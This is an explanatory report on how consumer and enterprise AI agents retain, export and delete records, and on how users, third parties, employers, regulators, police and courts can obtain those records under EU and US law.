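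Privacy critics also have a point, since a screenshot of an inbox or a bank account is more sensitive than most chats, and OpenAI could keep it for 90 days, three times as long. OpenAI may since have dropped the longer period. The agent's replacement, ChatGPT Work, has a similar browser, and *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives no separate retention period for it and refers users to their general data settings. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI promises deletion within 30 days, with the usual exceptions, in *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*. If OpenAI has dropped the 90-day period, either it didn't need to keep the data that long or it now accepts that it will miss some abuse.

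### Settings in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The table compares current consumer products, based on OpenAI's pages, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). On work accounts, the employer controls many of these settings.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default period | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months |
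| Time to erase after deletion | 30 days | 30 days | Depends on Google's general policy |
| Way to save less | Temporary chat, kept up to 30 days | Incognito chat, not used for training | "Keep Activity" off, kept 72 hours |
| What can remain after deletion | Separately saved files, de-identified training data | Flagged content for 2 years, safety scores for 7, de-identified training data for 5 | Chats that human reviewers have read, for 3 years |

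Gemini Spark, Google's agent with its own remote browser, works only when Keep Activity is on, so its users can't choose the 72-hour retention period that applies when the setting is off. They can delete chats by hand at any time, but the shortest period they can set for automatic deletion is three months.

When a user asks Gemini in Chrome about a web page, Google temporarily logs the page's content to the user's account but doesn't show it on the activity page. Deleting Gemini activity doesn't remove Spark's cookies or the files on its remote computer, which have separate controls.

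Anthropic now saves conversations in its Chrome side panel to the user's history, as it announced in *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. Anthropic advises users not to open the panel on pages with information they don't want stored. Claude also shares memories between ordinary chats and cloud-based agent tasks, according to Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*. A remark in a chat could therefore influence what the agent does weeks later.

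Removing all traces of a task from ChatGPT can take several steps. Deleting a conversation also deletes any Gmail or calendar data in it, but disconnecting Gmail only stops future access, according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*. The user has to delete saved files, memories and browser cookies separately, and archiving a chat only hides it. Some ChatGPT Work conversations also stay on the user's computer, according to OpenAI's Indonesian-language release notes, *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis* (2026).

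### What an export contains

ChatGPT users can request a copy of their data through the settings. It can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. The ZIP file contains the chat history and "other relevant account data". OpenAI doesn't specify whether the file includes screenshots, tool calls or the model's reasoning.

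For university accounts, the conversations come as JSON, a text format that software can read easily. OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* explains how to upload the file to another account, where ChatGPT can refer to it in a new conversation, but this doesn't restore the original session. There seems to be no common format for moving an unfinished agent task between companies.

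Exports from other companies vary in quality. Beyond Enterprises' *Preserving Your AI Conversations*, a small firm's blog post, reports that Claude exported conversations only as JSON, Microsoft Copilot's export cut off the AI's replies, and Poe, an app that offers many companies' models, had no download option. These products may have improved since.

### Which records the law covers

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data and to details such as why a company has it. Article 17 lets them have the data erased in some circumstances, and Article 20 lets them take some of it to another service. California residents have similar rights to know, delete and receive their data in a portable format. Companies have one month to answer under the GDPR, which they can extend to three months, and 45 days in California, which they can extend to 90.

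No court appears to have ruled on how these rights apply to an agent's records, so the answers in the table are inferences from EU rulings and guidance about other records.

| Part of the record | Right to a copy | Right to take it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tool calls and results | Yes, where they concern the user | Mostly |
| Screenshots | Yes, where they concern the user | Probably |
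| The model's reasoning | Probably only the parts about the user | Probably not |
| Safety scores | Yes, while linked to the user | No |
| Inferred preferences | Yes | No |

Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that this included an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper. A safety score is also a judgement about someone's work, and an inferred preference is a judgement about the person.

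Reasoning text is harder to classify. In *YS* (2014), the court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file wasn't the applicant's personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. By that logic, a user could demand the part of a model's reasoning that mentions her weak wrists, but not the part that compares two drills. Google would struggle to argue that reasoning isn't user data at all, because it lists "model thinking steps" among the information it collects as people use Gemini.

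In a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF, the court held that a copy must also be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data, including extracts from documents if the person needs them to understand it. A list of tool calls alone might not meet this requirement.

Companies can refuse to reveal trade secrets, which probably include how a safety classifier works. But in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit checks, the court said that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person requesting it may see.

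The right to take data elsewhere is narrower, covering only data that the person provided and that the company processes under a contract or with consent. EU regulators' guidelines count observed activity, such as a search history, as data the person provided, but exclude the company's inferences. Google relies on its contract with users as its legal basis for processing data to run Gemini, but on its "legitimate interests" for detecting abuse. A user could therefore have the right to take a prompt from her history to another service, but not the copy Google uses to detect abuse.

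California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the right to know covers inferences a company makes about a consumer. The right to delete covers only information the company collected from the consumer, so a user might be able to see that an agent has labelled her a bargain hunter but be unable to make the company delete the label.

### Asking for the records of one order

Suppose a ChatGPT Pro subscriber in California asks her "dot" to buy the drill her brother recommended in an email. Dots are always-on agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The dot reads the email, chooses a shop and asks her to approve the purchase. She sees the merchant, item, total and card before confirming with her face or fingerprint. ChatGPT Wallet then pays with a substitute credential, so neither the dot nor the shop receives her real card details,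 according to OpenAI's Filipino-language release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026). The wrong drill arrives, and she wants every record of the order.

| Holder | What she can ask for | What it may withhold | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Conversation, screenshots, tool calls, memories and purchase record | Trade secrets, security details and perhaps the full reasoning | Up to 7 days for an export, 45 to 90 for a formal request |
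| Email provider | Her brother's message and records of the dot's access | Security details | None for the message, 45 to 90 days for the rest |
| Shop | Order, price and delivery details | Fraud checks, or everything if the shop is too small for the law to apply | 45 to 90 days |
| Card issuer | The payment | Data that federal financial privacy law covers instead | None for her statement |

She should export her history before deleting anything. She should also give the shop the order number, because it never had her real card number. OpenAI warns that approving a purchase doesn't prove the order went through, so she also needs the shop's confirmation. If she texted the dot, her messages passed through Linq, a company OpenAI uses to send and receive them. Linq would probably refer her to OpenAI.

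Many shops accept returns for only about 30 days, so a formal request may take too long. For an ordinary mistake, the export, the email and the order confirmation are probably enough to show whether her brother named the wrong drill, the dot misread his message or the shop sent the wrong item. A formal request is more useful when she suspects that a company has left something out.

A European user of a similar agent could more easily find out who else holds their data. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that people can normally demand the names of the organisations that received their data. California companies usually have to give only the categories of recipients.

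A company with a short retention period can also delete a record before the legal deadline for answering a user's request for it. If a Gemini user turns off Keep Activity and requests a copy of a chat the same day, Google could delete the chat almost four weeks before it has to respond, unless it sets a copy aside.

No published study or regulator's decision appears to have measured how well AI companies answer requests for agent histories, though individual users have complained. In *Data export not visible and privacy.chatgpt.com keeps cancelling my DL reqs*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, F0rkster reported three cancelled requests in a row. Someone suggested in reply that the account might belong to an employer, in which case the request would have to go through the employer.

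App makers have often failed to fulfill access requests. Between 2015 and 2019, Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann sent three rounds of requests to the makers of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany. Depending on the round, 19% to 26% of the companies were unreachable or didn't reply, and only 15% to 53% fulfilled the request. Large AI companies with automated exports probably reply more often, but their exports could still omit an agent's tool calls.

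### Why companies keep some data after deletion

In its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI reserves the right to keep deleted data to prevent fraud and abuse, meet legal duties and settle payment disputes. It also keeps a record of each erasure request to prove that it complied. The GDPR allows companies to keep data for legal duties and claims, and courts can suspend deletion. Some of these exceptions also help users. The drill buyer would find it harder to dispute the charge if deleting her chat also erased OpenAI's payment record.

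Anthropic's safety scores are harder to defend, because Anthropic can keep them for five years after deleting the flagged text. It could fix this by deleting the score along with the text, at least for users who were never banned.

Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, and deleting an account's activity doesn't delete those copies. But an agent's transcript may contain a name, a delivery address and an order number. If someone could identify the user from it, the GDPR still applies. Article 11 lets users supply extra details to help a company find data it can no longer link to them, so a user could give Google the order number and ask it to find the copy.

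### People who never used the agent

The drill buyer's brother never agreed to let OpenAI process his email, and he probably doesn't know that it did. If the GDPR applied, he would have rights over the personal data in his message. When a company gets people's data from someone else, Article 14 normally requires it to tell them within a month. But the company is exempt if telling them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and a provider whose agents read millions of inboxes would probably rely on that exemption.

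Google acknowledges that Gemini processes other people's data, for example when a user asks for a summary of a contact's email. It says this serves legitimate interests. That explanation appears in a privacy notice for Gemini users, which the contact has little reason to read.

Even if the brother guessed what had happened, OpenAI would have trouble answering him. It would have to search other people's private conversations for his name, and might find records about a stranger with the same name. Confirming that it had his email could also reveal that his sister used an agent. OpenAI could give him only the passages about him and leave out her account details, but he would still know that he had sent the email to her.

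OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a form that people without accounts can use to ask OpenAI to stop information about them from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI asks for links to chats that mention them, which the brother wouldn't have for his sister's private conversation. Keeping his name out of future responses wouldn't remove his email from her history.

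Erasing the brother's email could harm his sister, who may need it to show why the dot bought the drill. If he asked for erasure, a fair compromise might be to keep the product name and remove everything else he wrote. He usually couldn't use the GDPR against her, because it exempts purely personal or household activities. That exemption doesn't cover the provider.

Anthropic strongly advises against using its browser agents for actions involving other people's personal data. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most tasks involving an inbox. It also leaves users responsible for protecting people whom the provider could protect more reliably. Providers could delete the text of other people's emails soon after a task ends, as long as the originals are still in the user's inbox. This would give the brother some protection even if he never learned that the record existed.

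## What employers and administrators can read

When an employee uses an agent through a work account, her employer usually decides how long the records are kept and who can read them. The employer's administrators can often read the full transcript. For Claude accounts that an employer provides, Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* treats the employer as the data controller and refers staff to the employer's own policies.

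### How an administrator gets a transcript

Suppose the engineering firm gives its staff Claude Enterprise accounts, and the employee uses Cowork on her laptop to order the drill bits. Cowork sends its requests to Anthropic's servers. If the firm has turned on the Compliance API, which lets a customer's software fetch staff records, Anthropic saves the session on those servers without installing anything extra on the laptop.

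The account's primary owner creates an access key. Software using that key can request a list of sessions, for example from the past week, that shows each employee's email address, the product and the times. The administrator can then pick a session and download its transcript, usually within minutes of the order. The transcript contains the employee's instructions, the inbox search, the text of the workshop manager's email and the order. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* warns that credentials and personal data are not masked. Each tool result is cut off at 10,000 bytes by default, but the administrator can raise the limit to about a megabyte. The transcript leaves out images and the model's reasoning.

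OpenAI's business customers instead download log files that nobody can edit, each covering about ten minutes. OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days, so a customer that wants to keep them longer has to download them continuously. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes traces for every run of the agents that a company's staff share in ChatGPT, including calls to connected apps and changes to an agent's memory.

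Companies often pass the records to other software. Legal-discovery tools search them for evidence, and security monitoring systems combine them with other logs to raise alerts. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists Above Security, whose software investigates how employees use Claude and looks for "insider risk". *As workplace surveillance grows* (Bussewitz, 2026) cites a study by three US universities which found that common monitoring programs had shared workers' names and email addresses with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. The study wasn't about agent records, but employers should check what their vendors do with those records.

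### Retention periods and deleted conversations

| Product | Period | If the employee deletes the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu logs | 30 days | The log probably keeps it, because nobody can edit the log |
| Claude Enterprise chats | Indefinite, unless the employer sets a period | The employer sees that a chat existed, but not its text |
| Claude agents on an employee's computer | 6 years by default | The transcript stays, at least for the Office add-ins |
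| Cowork in the cloud | No default period | The employer can't retrieve it |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Set by the employer | It stays searchable until Microsoft permanently deletes it |
| Gemini app | 1 to 36,500 days, or indefinite | The employee can't see it, but administrators can if a retention rule or hold applies |

Microsoft copies Copilot prompts and replies into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox. She can't open the folder, but compliance staff can search it. Even if the employer sets a one-day retention period, permanent deletion can take 16 days. If she leaves and the company deletes her account, messages covered by a retention policy remain in an inactive mailbox. A separate audit log, which Microsoft keeps for 180 days by default, records who used Copilot, when, and which files it opened. It identifies each message without including the text.

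In June 2026, Google gave administrators retention rules and legal holds for the Gemini app in Vault, its legal-discovery tool (Google, 2026). Both override an employee's choice to turn off her history. But a new rule can take 24 hours to take effect, and according to Google's *Retain Gemini app messages with Vault*, Vault doesn't keep messages that employees delete in the meantime.

Google starts the retention period at the last message in a conversation. Anthropic starts a separate period for each request an agent makes on an employee's computer, so the earliest records of a long session are deleted first.

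### What administrators can't see

Anthropic's transcripts leave out sessions under zero data retention (ZDR) and any use of its coding agent through an API key or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. According to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, recording starts only when the customer turns on the Compliance API, so a firm that turns it on after an incident will find no earlier records. The coding agent also saves unencrypted transcripts on the employee's machine for 30 days by default, which may give the employer another source.

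When an administrator filters Cowork's cloud sessions by employee, the results exclude sessions that belong to an agent, even though records of them exist. If an employee had scheduled Cowork to reorder drill bits every Monday, a search under her name wouldn't find those runs.

Personal accounts are a much larger gap. In a July 2026 law-firm survey reported by KQ2, 57.6% of workers used AI tools for work, and 36.8% did so at least partly through a personal account. CIO Influence reports that Harmonic Security, which sells AI monitoring software, classified nearly 2 million minutes of AI sessions and found that 64.5% of activity on personal and free accounts was for business. The employer can't get those records from the provider, and SecurityBrief US notes that employees may take them when they leave.

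The Dutch city of Eindhoven found in October 2025 that staff had uploaded residents' personal data to public AI websites. *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the council couldn't establish how much. Dutch media later put the figure at more than 1,000 documents in a single month.

A personal account isn't always private on a work computer. Microsoft's compliance software can capture prompts and replies from consumer ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek if the employer sets it up to.

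### Telling the agent from the employee

Employers need these records because an agent often acts with an employee's permissions, and other systems may then record its actions as the employee's. Google's Workspace Studio lets staff build agents called flows that work in Gmail, Drive and other services. Google's *Workspace Studio log events* explains that when a flow acts in one of these services, the service's log names the flow's owner as the person who acted. If a flow emailed a price list to the wrong customer, the Gmail log could make it look like the owner's mistake.

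Google began fixing this in August 2026, when it also started letting flows send emails instead of only drafting them. *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced that logs would identify the flow as well as its owner, but only for newly created flows. For older flows, an administrator has to compare the times in the Studio log with those in the Gmail log. The Studio log also records whether a user approved an agent's action, which could matter a great deal to an employee facing discipline.

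Shared agents create the opposite problem. When staff ask a ChatGPT workspace agent for something in Slack, a workplace messaging app, the agent generally connects to other apps through a shared connection or one its builder set up. A connected app's log may therefore show the shared account or the builder's name, so the employer needs the agent's own record to find out who made the request.

### What a transcript reveals about a worker

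An email log might show that an employee wrote to the workshop manager at 10:14, while a transcript of her session with the agent could show that she first asked what a pilot hole was, rejected three drafts and complained about the manager. A supervisor could use the transcript to judge how she thinks and how much help she needs, which is hard to learn from her finished work.

It can also reveal things she never typed. If she asks the agent to find a free afternoon for a hospital appointment, the tool result may contain her whole calendar. Harmonic's study found that 45.6% of personal AI activity took place on plans that employers pay for, which means many employers probably already hold such material.

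Transcripts can also let people get around a company's other access controls. An IT administrator who has no right to open the personnel director's files could read their contents in a transcript if the director's agent had opened them. *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats* (Wilkins, 2026) calls a new Anthropic product for employers a workplace surveillance tool. Employers can answer that they are responsible for what their agents do and can't investigate a leak or a wrong order without the records. That justifies keeping the transcripts, but not letting a manager browse them to judge someone's work.

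### Legal limits in Europe

European employers need a specific purpose for monitoring staff, and some also need the agreement of employees' representatives. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the Lombardy regional government €50,000. The region had kept employees' email metadata for 90 days, browsing logs for 12 months and helpdesk logs for nearly ten years, according to DLA Piper's *The Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees' email metadata privacy breach* (2025). The region argued that email was an essential work tool. Freshfields' *Retention of employee metadata* explains that the Garante still treated such long retention as remote monitoring, which required a union agreement the region didn't have.

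The Garante's guidance generally allows employers to keep email metadata for up to 21 days without that procedure, according to ADVANT Nctm. The guidance doesn't cover agent transcripts, but they reveal far more than metadata. OpenAI's logs last 30 days, and Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* sets a minimum of 30 days for custom periods. Anthropic's six-year default is about 100 times the 21-day limit. An Italian employer would be wise to get an agreement before turning on either company's compliance interface.

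Employers also have to tell staff what they keep. Portolano Cavallo's *Corporate email and employee rights* describes a March 2026 decision against a company that kept email backups for five years after employees left and browsing logs for 12 months, without mentioning either in its privacy notice.

In Germany, an employer must reach agreement with the works council, the elected body that represents staff, before introducing AI that can monitor them. According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a court can suspend a system introduced without this agreement. The EU's AI Act will also require employers to inform workers' representatives before using high-risk AI at work, under the same article as the postponed six-month logging duty.

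Works councils can influence when managers may read the logs. Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* describes a case in Hesse about an agreement that set conditions for using log data to monitor performance and behaviour. The court upheld the agreement but ruled that the works council couldn't force the employer to negotiate wider data protection terms.

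German law may also encourage employers to keep no records. Bird & Bird reports that in January 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that an employer didn't need the works council's consent to let staff use ChatGPT voluntarily through private accounts. HR Policy Global's *Germany* (2024) lists the conditions, which include not monitoring network traffic and having no contract with OpenAI for log data. An employer can therefore avoid months of negotiation by giving up records it would need after an incident. These rules may change, because the German government wants to make it easier to introduce AI at work.

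### Weaker rules in the United States

US law places fewer limits on employers. Federal law generally lets an employer read messages stored on a system it provides. New York requires employers that monitor email or internet use to tell new staff in writing and get their acknowledgement. That law is probably broad enough to cover agent transcripts, but the maximum penalty is $500 for a first violation and $3,000 for a third.

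The New York law doesn't require an employer that gives this notice to show that reading a transcript is necessary, to delete it by a certain date or to consult employee representatives. The engineering firm could keep Anthropic's six-year default in New York after adding a page to its hiring documents, but the same setting could lead to a fine in Italy.

### Safeguards against misuse

One safeguard is to let some people manage the system without letting them read transcripts. In Anthropic's Claude Enterprise, an ordinary administrator's key can open only the activity feed, which records events such as the creation of a chat. Reading transcripts requires a separate compliance key, which only an owner can create, according to Classmethod's *What you can do with Claude Enterprise's Compliance API*. The engineering firm could give the first key to its IT staff and the second to its lawyer.

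The compliance key is still very powerful. An administrator can't filter the list of sessions on employees' computers by person, so investigating one employee means listing everyone's sessions. At 20 tasks each working day, the firm would have about 30,000 transcripts after six years. Anthropic allows 600 requests a minute, so at one request per transcript, someone with the key could download them all in 50 minutes. Google's Vault also gives investigators broad access. They organise their investigations into "matters", but Google's *Use Vault to search Gemini app* warns that a matter doesn't restrict which data they can search.

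Requiring two people's approval would make such searches harder to abuse. Google's investigation tool can require a written justification and, for bulk actions, a second reviewer. A separate setting controls whether administrators can view content. A firm using Anthropic could keep its compliance key in a password vault that releases it only after two people agree, one of whom could be an employee representative.

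Anthropic adds an entry to the activity feed whenever someone queries the compliance data. The entry identifies the key used, not the person, so each reviewer should have their own key so that the log shows who read what. Someone outside the team that reads the transcripts should check these entries, or the reviewers would be supervising themselves.

Anthropic's documentation doesn't mention alerting employees when someone opens their transcripts. Telling an employee immediately could ruin a fraud investigation, but the employer could tell them once it ends. Benjamin Granger of Qualtrics, which sells employee survey software, argues in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) that secrecy turns listening to staff into monitoring them.

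### Evidence on awareness and misuse

There is little evidence about how employers use these powers. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, writes that no employer has been shown to have disciplined someone for what they typed into a company AI tool. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since an employee may never learn that a transcript led to a bad appraisal. Workers told Bussewitz that employers misuse or rely too heavily on other monitoring data. One pharmacist said her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments, and managers told her to spend less time with patients.

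Many workers may not know that these records exist. In a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 US employees who had worked with AI, only 22% said their employer monitored their AI use, according to Compensation Resources' *Survey*. Some of the others may not have been monitored, since an employer can keep transcripts for years without opening one. The July 2026 law-firm survey found that only 35.8% of workers had a clear written policy on what they could share with AI tools. Employers could also use such a policy to tell workers how long they keep transcripts, who may open them and for what reasons.

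## How regulators, police and courts obtain records

An employer can usually open its staff's transcripts through its own account, but regulators, police and courts normally have to demand them from a company. What they get depends on the type of demand they use.

| Route | Who receives the demand | What it takes | What the authority gets | Is the user told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act request | Provider of a high-risk AI system | A request that gives reasons | Technical documents and the logs the provider controls | Articles 21 and 74 don't require it |
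| US subpoena | Model provider or platform | Often no judge's approval | Name, session times, network address and payment details | Usually, by the provider |
| US court order | Model provider or platform | Specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation | Other account records, but normally not the text | Usually, by the provider |
| US warrant | Model provider or platform | Probable cause, shown to a judge | Prompts, outputs and files | Usually, unless a court forbids it |
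| Emergency request | Model provider or platform | Danger of death or serious injury | What the provider thinks could prevent the harm | Possibly only afterwards |
| Court's preservation order | A party to a lawsuit | Depends on the court | Nothing at first, as the party only has to keep the records | Not necessarily |
| Provider's own report | Nobody | The provider's own judgement | What the provider sends, within legal limits | OpenAI and Anthropic promise notice only for demands |

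### Requests under the EU AI Act

Under *Article 21* of the EU AI Act, the company that supplies a finished high-risk system, such as an agent that ranks job applicants, must give regulators its technical documents and automatic logs after a reasoned request. This duty starts in December 2027 for hiring agents. The company only has to provide logs it controls, so it may have no logs to give if they are on the deployer's servers. Logs only have to be kept for six months, so they may already have been deleted if a regulator asks later than that.

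The European Commission's *Article 74* gives authorities full access to the documentation and data sets that a provider used to develop a high-risk system. Authorities can see the source code only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have failed. This material describes how a company built an agent, not what the agent did on a particular day. But Article 74 also extends the EU's general product-inspection powers to deployers, so an authority could ask the hiring firm directly for its logs.

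The EU's AI Office normally supervises an agent if the same company developed both the agent and its underlying model. National authorities normally supervise agents built on another company's model. If a national authority can't get information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*.

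A company may ignore a simple request from the European Union's AI Office, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. If the Office issues a formal decision instead, refusing can cost the company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Under the EU's July 2026 amendments, the Office's officials can also enter business premises, copy data and order a company to retain records. They can use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act, so they couldn't simply pass a transcript to police investigating a fraud.

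### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets out three main ways for US police to demand records under the Stored Communications Act. Suppose they suspect that a customer of the engineering firm's platform used an agent to send fake invoices. With a subpoena, they can learn who pays for the account and when and from where that person connected. With a court order, they can get other account records, such as the time and size of each model request, but to obtain the order they must offer specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation.

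Police normally need a warrant to read the prompts and outputs. A judge must find probable cause, meaning a fair likelihood that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

A subpoena to the model provider may not identify the suspect, because the account belongs to the platform. The provider would hand over the platform's name and payment details, and police would then have to ask the platform which of its customers sent the invoices.

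The statute lets police obtain the content of some messages more than 180 days old without a warrant, using a subpoena or court order, if they notify the customer, and they can delay the notice. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and technology companies commonly insist on one. Under a policy in force since January, OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or equivalent before giving US police any content.

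It isn't settled whether the statute covers AI companies. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does, because courts have for more than 20 years treated data that people send to websites as electronic communications, even though a computer receives it. Federal agents cited the statute when they sought a warrant for ChatGPT records, though Pfefferkorn acknowledges that they may have copied the wording from a standard form.

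The statute's rules for remote storage and processing services apply only if the provider has no authority to access customers' content for other purposes. A provider that trains on prompts or reviews them for misuse might therefore fall outside those rules, although it could still count as a communication service.

Classifier labels could also cause disputes over whether police need a warrant. OpenAI calls the labels metadata, which police can get without one. But the legal definition of content includes information about a message's "substance, purport, or meaning", and a label reading "possible self-harm" seems to fit that definition.

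Police can stop records from expiring while they prepare their case. If they ask, which they can do without a judge's approval, a provider must keep its existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if they renew the request. Suppose an agent sent the fake invoices on 1 March and the provider deletes logs after 30 days. If police asked on 25 March, the log would still have six days left, and renewing the request would preserve it until 21 September. If they asked on 5 April, the log would probably be gone.

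The government doesn't have to tell customers when it obtains account records or uses a warrant for content. OpenAI promises to tell users before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. Anthropic makes a similar promise, but it generally asks authorities seeking a business customer's records to contact that customer first. An employee might therefore depend on her employer to tell her about the request.

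In an emergency, OpenAI can disclose records without any of these documents. The officer must explain the danger, why there is no time to get legal process, and how the data would help.

Private parties to a lawsuit face other obstacles. OpenAI (2026) accepts US civil subpoenas only if they were issued by one of two courts in California or validated there. It may also object if the requester hasn't first tried to get the records from their opponent. A merchant in a dispute over 500 drill bits would therefore probably have to start with the engineering firm or its platform.

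### How many requests the companies receive

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 government requests for the first half of 2026, up from 71 in the second half of 2024. The numbers in brackets show how many requests led to disclosure, where the company has published this.

| Company and period | Account records | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
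| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 (0) |

Requests from authorities to OpenAI grew elevenfold in 18 months but are still rare. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 794 requests would be roughly one per million users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 83% of content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. The 62 successful content requests covered 84 accounts, which suggests most targeted a single person.

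Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data from 29 accounts, compared with two requests for content from eight accounts. Police may often ask for records to be preserved and then never obtain them, or obtain them in a later period. As of July 2026, Anthropic (2026) had published no figures on government requests for the first half of the year.

National security requests are counted separately, and US law lets companies publish only broad ranges for them. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, so it may have received none, or more than three times its 75 ordinary content requests. OpenAI's figures also leave out requests to employers, platforms, tool servers and merchants. Those requests probably matter more for agents than for chatbots.

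Demand for agent records is likely to grow. In June 2026, the president ordered the Department of Justice to prioritise prosecutions for AI-enabled hacking, including the use of agents to access data illegally, according to Baker McKenzie.

### Warrants and chats used as evidence

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT records became public in October 2025. An undercover agent was talking to the unidentified administrator of websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator described his use of ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. Investigators used those exchanges to ask OpenAI for the account they came from, its other conversations, and the user's name, address and payment details, and OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet.

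Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers that warrant properly targeted but worries that broader ones will follow. If OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can probably find everyone who typed something similar. Google faced similar "reverse" demands to identify everyone who had been near a crime scene. They grew to more than a quarter of the US warrants it received, and Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it couldn't comply. OpenAI's policy requires each request to identify the account unambiguously, which should rule out the broadest searches if OpenAI enforces it.

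The FBI has also used a warrant to obtain a known suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. Police can sometimes get chat records from a suspect's phone instead of the AI company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes a vandalism case in which the suspect reportedly gave officers his phone passcode and they found ChatGPT conversations about smashing windscreens. KEYT reports that prosecutors have also cited ChatGPT requests in the arson case over California's Palisades Fire.

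These cases concern what people typed into chatbots. No publicly known warrant appears to have targeted an agent's tool calls or screenshots. Those would be harder to interpret, because searching them for "how to hide a body" could match someone who asked that question or someone whose agent had opened a crime novel.

### The New York Times preservation order

In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API output that it would normally have deleted. *The New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI over copyright, wanted to search the output for evidence. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API use, including chats that users had deleted. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention.

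OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad and conflicted with its promises to users. OpenAI stored the data separately and limited access to a small, audited legal and security team. The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI said it still held a limited set of data from April to September, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It said it wasn't giving that data to the newspaper or the court at the time.

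The newspaper did win access to other conversations. In November 2025, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

OpenAI had to keep chats that users deleted in June 2025, even though those users had nothing to do with the copyright dispute. Other authorities might also be able to obtain these chats. OpenAI says it can use the preserved data only to meet legal obligations, but a valid warrant would seem to create one.

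### Do people keep a privacy right in these records?

The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, but courts disagree about how far it covers records held by a company. Under the "third-party doctrine", people can lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers.

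Some recent rulings favour the government. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), Pennsylvania's highest court held that police didn't need a warrant to find out who had searched Google for certain words. Colorado's highest court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2023, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude weren't confidential enough for lawyer-client privilege, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities. Prosecutors could use similar reasoning in a Fourth Amendment dispute over a search, although *Heppner* was about privilege.

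The strongest ruling for users is *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a robbery had made Google identify phones within 150 metres of a credit union. The court held by six votes to three that this was a search, even though the users had switched on location tracking and police had obtained only about two hours of data. The majority compared the data to "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars" that people store with a company but still consider their own, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026).

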